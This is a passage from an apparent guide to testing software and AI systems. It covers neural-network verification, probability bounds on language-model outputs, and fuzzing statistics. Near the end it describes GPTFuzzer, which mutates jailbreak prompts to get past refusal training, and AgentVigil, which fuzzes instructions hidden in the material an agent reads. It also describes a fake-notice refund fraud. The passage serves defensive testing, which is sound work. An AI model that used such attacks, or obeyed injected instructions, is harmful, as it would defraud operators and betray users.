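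Turing's proof concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle list them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Practical tools therefore either return no answer for some programs or over-approximate the set of reachable states and raise false alarms.

Loops and recursion are hard because the tool needs an *invariant*, a fact that stays true on every round, and a person or program has to find it. *ConVer* (2026) uses language models for part of this work, having them write short contracts that state what each function assumes and guarantees. On 24 difficult programs, this raised the share on which the analysis finished from 42% to 62%. On another 11 programs with loops or recursion, the best of three models succeeded on seven, and none of the models succeeded on the other four.

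### Bounds for a neural network

Simple neural networks are easier to check in one respect, because they pass numbers through a fixed series of layers and always finish. The start set is a set of inputs, the transition rule is the next layer's calculation, and the forbidden set contains the unacceptable outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the task as showing that the output Φ(x) lies outside a forbidden set S for every x in an input set X. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

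The standard approach is *bound propagation*, in which a tool passes a range of numbers through the network and works out the range of possible values at each layer. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interval arithmetic can raise a false alarm even on a tiny network. In one example, the network has a single input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first neuron minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron in [0, 1] and therefore computes the output range as [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. If the forbidden outputs are those above 0.3, the tool raises an alarm about an output that cannot occur. This happens because the calculation treats the two neurons as if they could have different values at the same time, although both depend on the same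 x.

One remedy is to split the input range and analyse each piece separately. For x in [0, 0.5], both neurons lie in [0, 0.5] and the difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The other half gives the same range for the difference. Four pieces give [−0.25, 0.25], which is enough to prove that no output exceeds 0.3. With n pieces the range is [−1/n, 1/n], so the tester can narrow it as far as the available computation allows.

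Splitting the input range into pieces and checking each one takes little computation with one input, but not with many. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and cutting each of their ranges in half produces 2^3072 pieces.

A tool can also track what the neurons have in common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses *zonotopes*, which describe a set by a centre and some directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1. Since x is never negative, both neurons also equal 0.5 + 0.5e, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0 without any splitting.

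Zonotopes lose precision when a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. If x ran from −1 to 1, the usual method would enclose each ReLU in the band 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. The tool would treat the two bands' errors as independent, so it would bound the difference between the ReLUs by [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting the range at zero solves this, because each ReLU is then a straight line on either side and the difference is exactly 0 again.

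The best current tools combine the two ideas in *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, set aside every piece that the bounds settle, split the rest and repeat. They often split on whether a ReLU is on or off. With k undecided ReLUs there can be 2^k cases, but good bounds usually settle most of them early.

### What current tools can settle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question has a network, an input set, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that runs a standard attack and then calculates bounds without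 splitting settled 1,551.

The winner's results varied a great deal between types of network:

| Type of network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
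| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a question is depends on more than the network's size. The photograph classifier is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 questions allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder for their size. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, yet the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unsettled. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined an actual language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. It certified bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, in GPT-2's first two layers, but those bounds don't extend to the text GPT-2 writes.

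The tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked at least one answer wrong or unsupported for eight of the 13, including one from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. Some of the questions have known answers because their creator built the networks from random logic formulas, in such a way that a forbidden output exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. (This also shows why the general problem is hard, since a fast method for all networks would be a fast method for all such formulas.)

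Most questions have no known answer, and for these the scoring accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. The people who set those questions had removed nearly all those for which a standard attack could find a counterexample, so the scores don't show whether ACT's extra proofs were correct. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

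The network in the proof can also differ from the one that runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. The organisers therefore checked counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and they concede that borderline cases may give different results in other setups.

### Who chooses the input set

A verifier proves a statement about a given set of inputs. In most of the competition's questions, that set is a small region around a test example. For the vision transformers, each colour value in a test picture may change by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. One benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

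A new photograph of the same object will almost never fall inside such a region, so the individual proofs don't cover it. Proofs for many pictures are still useful for estimating how often similar proofs would succeed on new ones. One network in the competition classifies 84% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that no change of up to 2/255 would make the answer wrong. The percentage should be similar for new pictures from the same source, but it may differ for pictures from a different camera.

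One benchmark for controllers of simple machines requires proofs that cover every state the system can be in, but its problems each have only two to six input numbers.

Text raises a further difficulty because a word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount such as 1/255. The sentence classifiers in the table take *embeddings* as input, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted the results to embeddings and computed the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

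Such a box contains points that are not the embedding of any sentence. A counterexample may therefore be an impossible input, and the shop can't tell from the 662 counterexamples how many sentences would fool the classifier. The box may also leave out a rewording that the researchers didn't think of, so even a correct proof can miss a reachable failure.

### One prompt, every answer

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why testers can't get a proof that covers all prompts to a language model by querying the model. Even if prompts are limited to n tokens, the only failure might be the one prompt left untried, so in the worst case a sound method has to try them all. To avoid this, a tool needs the set of prompts to have some structure it can exploit, such as a grammar that every prompt follows.

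*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the total probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a fixed prompt. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A *checker*, such as a list of banned strings or a trained classifier, labels each complete answer acceptable or unacceptable, and must always give the same answer the same label.

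BEAVER stores answers in a *token trie*, a tree that starts from the empty answer and adds one token at each branch. The tips of the tree are the *frontier*. Some are finished answers that the checker has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved tip. If that tip is a finished answer, the checker labels it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once, and each possible next token becomes a new tip.

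Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an order that is too old, and the checker rejects any answer that promises one. After some steps, the accepted answers have a total probability of 0.70, the rejected ones 0.05 and the unresolved ones 0.25. The probability that the assistant answers acceptably is 0.70 if all the unresolved answers turn out to be bad and 0.95 if they all turn out to be good. These are the lower and upper bounds, so the elicitation probability of a promised refund is between 0.05 and 0.30.

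Suppose the most probable unresolved tip is a finished answer with probability 0.08, and it promises the refund. The rejected total rises to 0.13, and the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer falls to 0.87. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt *risky* when that probability is below 0.9, so this step proves that the prompt is risky. The bounds are valid after every step, so a tester can stop whenever the budget runs out.

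No other order of expansion needs fewer runs of the model. Adding a token never makes an answer more probable, so any method that builds the tree from scratch must expand every unfinished answer whose probability is above a chosen *tolerance*, such as 0.001, to resolve everything above it. BEAVER expands only those answers. However, thousands of answers below the tolerance can add up to a large share of the probability. In a test of whether Qwen3-4B continues a text offensively, the final lower and upper bounds still averaged 0.684 and 0.908.

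The team tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking real email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. They compared BEAVER with a sampler that draws complete answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampler did on toxicity, and 1.2 times as many on code. On the short email answers, the two methods reached similar verdicts, but the sampler needed 13 times as many model runs.

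The factor of 7.6 applies only to testers who want certainty. On the toxicity prompts, Llama-3.3-70B gave toxic answers with a probability of at least 76% on average, yet the sampler certified only 34 of the 300 prompts as risky, because any one 32-token answer accounts for a tiny part of the total probability. A tester who accepts a statistical estimate can learn much more from the same samples. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are toxic, the true rate is almost certainly above 10%, since a rate of 10% would produce that result less than once in a billion tries. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds don't depend on chance, so they are the same on every run.

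BEAVER labels a prompt safe when the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable answer reaches 0.9, so a prompt that yields a free refund almost one time in ten could still be labeled safe. A shop could demand 0.999 instead, but BEAVER would then have to resolve nearly all of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, it left an average of 22% unresolved. BEAVER is therefore much better at proving that a prompt is dangerous than at proving that a bad answer is very rare.

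*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a similar tree but keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and sends the rest to a single end state. (PCTL is a notation for statements about how probable an event is.) The tree is therefore an under-approximation of the model's possible outputs. If the tool keeps 90% of the probability at each step, the tree may cover as little as 35% of the total probability after ten tokens, and finding no biased text in it does not rule out biased text in the other 65%. BEAVER also discards unlikely tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability as unresolved, so its bounds remain valid.

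### From single prompts to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts for each task at random from a larger collection, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. They could therefore use the number certified risky to calculate a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. For every model, at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection were risky, with 95% confidence. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but its detailed results include lower figures for the other two: at least 27% for code, and from 14% to about 90% for toxicity, depending on the model.

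These figures are lower bounds on the danger, because an undecided prompt counts as not risky. They also depend on who assembled the collection, and nobody has shown that real attackers choose prompts in the same proportions. The shop could instead draw prompts from its own operational profile.

BEAVER's bounds hold for one set of weights, one checker and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, with the model choosing tokens according to its unmodified probabilities. Many services change those probabilities to make answers more predictable, and the bounds don't apply to the changed version. If the checker doesn't flag a politely worded insult, the proof doesn't account for it. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial model.

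For models that reason before they answer, BEAVER's bound on the answer holds only for a particular piece of reasoning. The BEAVER paper sampled reasoning from two such models on the code task and examined the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

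### Agents in small worlds

An agent's next prompt depends on what it has just done, so a tester also has to track the states of its environment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for simple games. In one, a character crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

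The tool describes the current square in a prompt, reads the model's reply as a move and adds only the squares the move can lead to. This is forward analysis with a language model inside the transition rule, so it skips squares the model would never visit. When no new squares appear, a program called Storm calculates the exact probability of falling into the water.

Four of the five small models tested fall in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained for the game. The fifth, Mistral 7B, has a probability of exactly 0. But Mistral can reach only four squares, and the shortest route to the goal crosses seven. It never falls in because it never gets near the goal, and the safety property does not require it to finish the task.

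The result is exact if its assumptions hold, but they are strong. Gross and colleagues need a complete formal description of the environment. They also fix the random seed so that each prompt has one answer, but a different seed might produce a different agent. The model sees only the current state, whereas the shop's assistant reads the whole conversation. Even under these assumptions, analyzing one small reasoning model took more than four hours for the 17 states it could reach in the ice game, and in a simplified stock market the analysis had not finished after five hours.

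### Reachability without the guarantee

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply backward analysis inside the model. They treat generating an answer as a path through the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers inside it as it runs. Their forbidden set contains the activations at which a separate classifier labels the text so far as offensive. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of activations from which the path will enter the forbidden set within a fixed number of steps, whatever correction anyone applies. In practice, they estimate the tube for a model running without corrections.

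Control engineers calculate such tubes for aircraft and robots from equations of motion. An activation has thousands of dimensions, far too many for exact numerical methods, so Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network to estimate whether an activation lies in the tube. They write that a harmful completion is "inevitable" inside the tube, but this is true only of the exact tube, not the network's estimate of it.

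In their measurements on Llama2-7b, the more cautious of the two versions misses about 1.5% of the unsafe answers and flags about 25% of the safe ones, so the estimate is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation. If 14% of the model's answers were unsafe, as on one of the test collections, roughly three in five flagged answers would be safe.

More training wouldn't fully close the gap. The method represents the state as one layer's activation for the latest token, which leaves out the model's stored record of earlier tokens. Two conversations could therefore reach the same activation and then continue differently, and no function of that activation alone could give the correct result for both.

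The method may still be useful as a warning system, since it flags offensive text an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the text appears. It can also steer the model by adding a small vector to the activation, which made 73% of Llama2-7b's unsafe answers inoffensive. The other 27% remained unsafe, so a tester should evaluate the method as a classifier and measure its error rates on the traffic it will be used on.

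### Proofs about the wrong set

The easiest useful proofs for the shop concern the ordinary software around the model. The proof that nobody gets two refunds covers any sequence of requests, so it holds however badly the assistant behaves. Bounding the assistant's answers takes far more computing time. BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt, or up to 25 minutes for 300 prompts when it processes 32 at a time on one or two GPUs. At the batched rate, a day's 10,000 conversations would take about 14 hours, and the bounds would cover only the first 32 tokens of one reply in each.

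Neither kind of proof helps if the sets are wrong. Ariane 5's engineers relied on a range argument that was correct for Ariane 4's flight path. The forbidden set can also be wrong. Suppose the shop has proved that its software never refunds more than the price of the order. A customer with a half-price voucher pays £50 for a £100 coat, returns it and receives £100. The proof still holds, but the shop has lost £50 because it forbade refunds above the price instead of refunds above the amount paid.

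A proof can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the sets are its assumptions. Ordinary tests sometimes can, since a tester who places an order with a voucher and then returns the order will notice the extra £50. Engineers can also have the running system check whether each input belongs to the start set and record any that doesn't. This takes a few lines of code in the shop's order software, but with a proof about small changes to test pictures, nearly every real photograph would fall outside the start set and be recorded.

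## Fuzzing and the estimate of what remains untested

A fuzzer runs a program on generated inputs, sometimes thousands a second, and needs far less preparation than a proof. It can't show that untried inputs are safe, but its record of past runs gives some evidence about how much it has yet to find.

### The coverage-guided loop

Some fuzzers invent inputs from scratch, but the most popular ones change existing inputs and use *branch coverage* to decide which results to keep. A branch is one of the directions a program can take at a decision, such as "the voucher is valid" or "the voucher is not valid". The loop works like this:

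1. The tester supplies some *seeds*, which are usually ordinary inputs such as real order records.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and *mutates* it at random, for example by changing one character or deleting several.
3. It runs the program on the result, while extra code inside the program records which branches run.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for an engineer to examine.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it throws the input away.
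6. The fuzzer returns to step 2.

The popular fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer may also keep an input because it runs a known branch more often than before (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*).

Step 5 can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose the shop's checkout accepts the voucher code SAVE and compares codes one letter at a time. A fuzzer that tries random four-letter codes needs 26^4 = 456,976 attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects that SXQB gets one branch further than TXQB, so it keeps SXQB and mutates it. If each mutation replaces one random letter, and the fuzzer always works on its newest seed, the next correct letter takes about 4 × 26 = 104 attempts and the whole code about 416. The advantage disappears if the program compares the whole word in one step, because an almost correct code then reaches no new branch.

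Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs this kind of loop on more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million of its sessions from 878 projects. The fuzzers found many bugs soon after a project joined, because the bugs were already in the code. Coverage continued to rise in later sessions, and the fuzzers were more likely to find bugs when coverage had changed in either direction. Coverage may fall simply because developers have added code the fuzzer hasn't reached yet. The paper also cites an earlier finding that recent code changes introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzers found, which is a good reason to rerun the fuzzer after every change.

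### What the harness lets through

A fuzzer produces only a string of bytes. To fuzz a *library* (code that other programs call), a tester has to write a *harness*, a short program that turns those bytes into arguments and calls the library's functions in some order. The harness therefore limits what the fuzzer can reach.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zlib, a compression library. The harness sets up a data stream and compresses it. The library can also write an optional header, but only if the caller first supplies one through a separate function. The harness never calls that function, so no mutation of the input bytes can reach the header code. A report that lists only which functions ran would show the compression function as covered and hide the gap. FuzzAgent uses language-model agents to find such gaps and rewrite the harness. On 20 libraries, it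 reached 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz, at an average model cost of $3.17 per library.

A harness can also make calls that no correct program would make. In another example from Lyu and colleagues, the harness lets the fuzzer choose between two image formats but always sets aside memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer picks the larger format, the video encoder reads past the end of the memory and crashes. The fault is in the harness, but it looks like a library bug because the crash happens several layers inside the library.

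The shop could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose an engineer fuzzes the function that reads delivery notes, calling it directly, and it crashes on a note of 50,000 characters. The live shop's server blocks notes that long, but the flaw is still worth recording in case another team reuses the function without that limit.

False alarms of this kind can outnumber real bugs, especially when software writes the harnesses. *MASFuzzer* (2026) reports 43 distinct crashes, of which 27 came from the harness misusing the library. In *CKGFuzzer* (2024), the tool's own crash analysis attributed 168 of 199 crashes to misuse, and a manual check of a 10% sample agreed in every case. FuzzAgent inspects memory at the moment of the crash, and 102 of the 128 bugs it proposed were real. Developers don't always agree on what counts as misuse. *MASFuzzer* notes that when a caller passes a null pointer, the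 developers of libtiff see value in adding a check, while those of libass consider valid input the caller's responsibility.

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reachability test for crashes. A crash counts only if some harness that uses the library's public functions correctly can cause a crash at the same place. If only a call to an internal function can cause it, the crash is outside the threat model. No tool can decide for every program whether such a harness exists, so the paper's tool checks a weaker condition, whether a chain of calls leads from a public function to the code in question.

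They also audited 586 harnesses already in use on OSS-Fuzz and found 53 violations of their rules. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of them. Repairing the harnesses exposed two library bugs the faulty versions had hidden, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old. A faulty harness can therefore make a library look safer than it is, as well as raise false alarms.

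### Counting colours in an urn

If a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash, someone has to decide whether to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided, mostly from experience. Böhme suggested borrowing statistics from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of the animals.

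An urn is a common model for the same problem. Each input is a ball, and its colours are the branches it reaches. The fuzzer draws a ball, records its colours and puts it back. After n draws it has recorded S(n) different colours, and the task is to estimate how many the urn contains. The rare colours are the most useful evidence. If many colours have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

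Let f1 be the number of branches that exactly one input has reached, and f2 the number that exactly two have reached. For a large n, the *Chao2* estimate of the total is

S(n) + f1² / (2 × f2).

Suppose the fuzzer has reached 900 branches, 40 of them once and 10 twice. The estimated total is 900 + 40² / (2 × 10) = 980, so about 80 branches remain unreached.

The formula is easy to derive if all the rare branches are equally rare. Let λ be the average number of times the fuzzer has reached each of them. Under the usual Poisson model of rare events, f2 is λ/2 times f1, and f1 is λ times the number never reached. Here f2/f1 is 10/40, so λ is 0.5 and the number never reached is 40/0.5 = 80. If some branches are much rarer than others, the true number is higher, so Chao2 is best read as an estimate of the minimum.

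A second formula estimates that each further input will reach f1/n new branches on average. If f1 is 40 and the fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs, that is 40/100,000, or one new branch every 2,500 inputs. The estimate comes from treating each past input in turn as if it had come after all the others. The new branches it would have added are those that no other input reached. These add up to f1 over all n inputs, so the average is f1/n.

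This also gives a rough limit on the chance of a crash. Böhme treats an input that exposes an error as a colour of its own. If no input has caused a crash so far, the chance that the next one does can't exceed the chance that it shows a new colour, which can't exceed the expected number of new colours it shows.

The limit can be very loose, because one input often reaches many new branches at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of branches seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so f1/n becomes 10.21, which is useless as a limit on a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one branch no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was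 a fifth of that of f1/n, and a tester who stopped at a chosen risk level would have wasted a seventh as much time.

All these figures describe only the next input from this fuzzer. They bound its detection rate, but a customer's next message comes from a completely different distribution.

### Predicted ceilings

The urn has a fixed number of colours, so coverage should eventually level off. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues looked for this in *Reachable Coverage* (2023), using week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs, which took more than a century of computing time. Coverage visibly approached a ceiling for only one program. For most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added roughly the same number of branches. This is hard to notice on a graph with a linear time axis, because the curve always seems to be flattening.

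Engineers can also estimate the maximum coverage without running the program, by listing which functions can call which. These estimates are poor and can be too low or too high. Liyanage and colleagues examined the tool OSS-Fuzz uses for this on 138 programs. In most of them, the fuzzer had already run more functions than the tool considered reachable. Such tools easily miss calls whose destination the program chooses while running. Yet in most programs, about 30% or more of the functions the tool listed had never run. In 72% of the programs, coverage had not grown in five months, so the fuzzers will probably never reach many of those functions.

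The statistical estimates are more accurate on small programs. The team tested five programs with at most 228 blocks of code each, and the fuzzer reached everything it could in them within a million inputs. After an initial period, six of the seven formulas tested came within 15% of the true value. The team then tried six larger programs. The table shows how many blocks the fuzzer had run after a day and after a week, and the total that Chao2 predicted after the first day.

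| Program | After a day | Predicted total | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ffmpeg (video) | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 (fonts) | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| jasper (images) | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| readelf (program files) | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |
| jsoncpp (data files) | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| gif2png (images) | 486 | 486 | 506 |

In five of the six cases, the fuzzer passed the predicted total within the week. This is consistent with the theory, since Chao2 estimates a minimum, but it makes the estimate a bad guide to when to stop. The most worrying results are in the last two rows, where all seven formulas predicted after a day that nothing was left to find, and the fuzzer then found more in both programs. In a simulation based on the same runs, the estimates contained almost no information about the ceiling until the fuzzer had generated about a tenth of the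 inputs needed to reach it.

### When the fuzzer changes the odds

Coverage guidance may be one cause of these low estimates. The urn model assumes that the odds stay the same from draw to draw, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps and mutates it, and many of the mutants reach the same branch. A branch that only one input had reached may soon have hundreds of hits. This lowers f1 even though just as much code remains unseen, so both formulas can give answers that are too low.

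*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* argues that in a coverage-guided, or greybox, run, testers can't estimate the remaining chance of a bug directly and should use the estimated chance of new coverage as an upper limit. Lee and Böhme's method also improves on f1/n in these runs, with as little as a tenth of the error.

A more convenient approach is to wait until the bias has faded, which Liyanage has suggested happens once f1 falls to equal f2. The run in the earlier example, with 40 branches seen once and 10 seen twice, is well short of that point. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), set out a plan to test this. They will run the same fuzzer with and without coverage guidance and check whether the two predicted ceilings agree when f1 equals f2. They will also use programs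 they generate themselves, so that they know the true ceilings.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check. The estimates usually group inputs by time, for example into 15-minute periods. Regrouping the inputs by hour shouldn't change an estimate much, so an estimate that changes a lot is unreliable. Both papers describe experiments that had not yet been run, and until there are results, the f1 = f2 rule is a conjecture and shouldn't be used for certification.

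### The price of the next bug

Adding computers makes fuzzing much faster at finding known vulnerabilities but helps very little in finding additional ones. Böhme and Falk studied almost 300 programs, using more than four years of computing time. With 512 times as many machines, LibFuzzer would find the same known vulnerabilities in under a minute instead of 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional vulnerability found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again.

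The urn model explains the difference. If one input in a million triggers a bug, the fuzzer needs about a million inputs to find it, and twice as many machines produce them in half the time. Now suppose one input in a thousand triggers a program's first bug, one in ten thousand triggers its second, and so on. A run of a million inputs will probably find the first three or four bugs, but a run of ten million will probably find only one more, because each bug takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before it.

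Böhme and Falk calculated the machine counts by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines and assuming that coordination adds no overhead, so the real counts would be higher. The pattern also has exceptions. In one program, coverage suddenly rose faster after a long slow period, probably because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the code.

They illustrate the consequences with an imaginary case. Google fuzzes with 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then rents 100 times as many, finds five more bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five. This is reassuring only if the attacker uses the same setup. Someone who writes a harness for a function that Google never fuzzed is searching a different set of bugs, and the first ones may be easy to find. For the same reason, a tester whose fuzzer has stopped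 finding anything will usually gain more from a new harness or different seeds than from more machines. A bug that a developer has found but not fixed is also easy for anyone else to find.

### Neurons in place of branches

Code coverage means very little for a neural network. The program that runs an image classifier does the same multiplications for every picture, so a single test may run nearly all the code. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which contain no branches.

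In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute for code coverage. It is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold on at least one test. They hoped that a set of tests that activated more neurons would find more failures, just as tests that run more code tend to find more bugs.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took standard algorithms that alter pictures until a classifier gets them wrong, and added a reward for activating more neurons. Higher neuron coverage made the tests expose fewer failures, look less natural and push the classifier's answers towards a few classes.

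A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that never runs, so an unreached branch is a definite gap in testing. The analogy with neurons is imperfect, because a neuron that has never been active isn't a gap in the same sense, and one that has been active may still be involved in failures no test has found. For example, a driving network might have one neuron that responds to snow and another that responds to roadworks. One picture of each gives 100% coverage of the two neurons, but the network may fail only on roadworks in snow. If k neurons can each be on or off, there are up to 2^k combinations, but neuron coverage only counts how many of the k neurons have been active. Rewarding a fuzzer for neuron coverage can also steer it towards pictures no camera would record, since a strange picture is often the easiest way to activate an inactive neuron.

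### Generated pictures with no right answer

Even a tool that ignores neuron coverage can produce pictures that don't test anything. If it distorts a handwritten 5 into a smudge, any answer from the classifier counts as a failure, although no answer would be right. The tool may also turn the 5 into a clear 6, then record a failure when the classifier correctly reads it as a 6.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as something the classifier is meant to classify, but these checks agreed with the human assessors only 78% of the time. Some of the accepted inputs no longer matched their original label.

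Invalid pictures can make up a far larger share of the reported failures than of the generated pictures. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 pictures, of which 160 (16%) are invalid. If the classifier gives the "wrong" answer on half of the invalid pictures and on 5% of the other 840, the tool reports 80 + 42 = 122 failures, and about two thirds of them are meaningless. An engineer should therefore check the failures by hand before anyone quotes a failure rate.

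An invalid input can still be reachable. A dirty scanner can produce a smudge, for example, and a good system should then ask for a new scan. This is sensible to test, but the tester first has to decide what the right behaviour is.

### Fuzzing language models and agents

Systems such as FuzzAgent use language models to fuzz ordinary code, which has branches. Fuzzing a language model itself requires different seeds, mutations and ways to judge the results. *GPTFuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) takes its seeds from prompts that people wrote to get past a model's refusal training. Another language model mutates them by rephrasing, shortening, extending or combining them. A trained classifier judges the answers, and the fuzzer keeps the prompts that worked.

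*AgentVigil* (2025) applies fuzzing to agents by mutating instructions hidden in the material an agent reads while carrying out a user's task, and concentrating on the versions that look most promising. On AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks, it succeeded 71% of the time against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini, nearly twice the rate of earlier attacks. The 71% is a detection rate, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet such an attack.

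A fuzzer that keeps only successful attacks has lost the main advantage of coverage, which is credit for partial progress. It is in the position of the fuzzer facing a voucher check that compares the whole word at once. To restore some guidance, the tester has to choose something else to count:

| What counts as new | Example in the shop | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A branch in the software around the model | The payment code rejects a refund | Everything the model does before that |
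| A sequence of tool calls | Search reviews, look up order, refund | Good and bad refunds with the same sequence |
| A type of conversation from a fixed list | Complaint about a late parcel, in Portuguese | Types nobody put on the list |
| A pattern of activations far from all earlier ones | No plain description | Differences that don't matter count as new |

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), in the last row, treats an input as new if the network's activations are more than a chosen distance from those of every earlier input. A smaller distance makes more inputs count as new, so measured coverage depends partly on the distance the tester chooses.

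Tool calls are probably the most practical choice for an agent, because they are easy to record and lead directly to real effects. The species formulas work for them because, as Böhme notes, any discrete property of a program's behaviour can serve as a species. Suppose the shop generates 5,000 conversations at random and sees 60 different sequences of tool calls, 12 of them once and 6 twice. The Chao2 estimate of the total number of sequences is 60 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 72, and the next new sequence should take about 5,000/12 ≈ 420 more conversations.

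The shop could run the fuzzer until new sequences almost stop appearing and still miss the fake management notice. A fraudulent refund uses the same two calls as an honest one, so it adds nothing to the count of new sequences. The shop also needs a way to recognise the fraud. Böhme warns that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure the tester's checks can detect, and a memory checker for ordinary code is much more dependable than a classifier that reads conversations for signs of fraud.

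According to Böhme, the statistics still work when the model's answers are random, as long as the runs are independent and the odds stay the same. The odds change if one test alters the conditions for another, for example by using up an order's only refund. Böhme's remedy is to restore the whole environment to the same state before each test, which for the shop means resetting the order database 5,000 times.

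## Searching for inputs that cause failure

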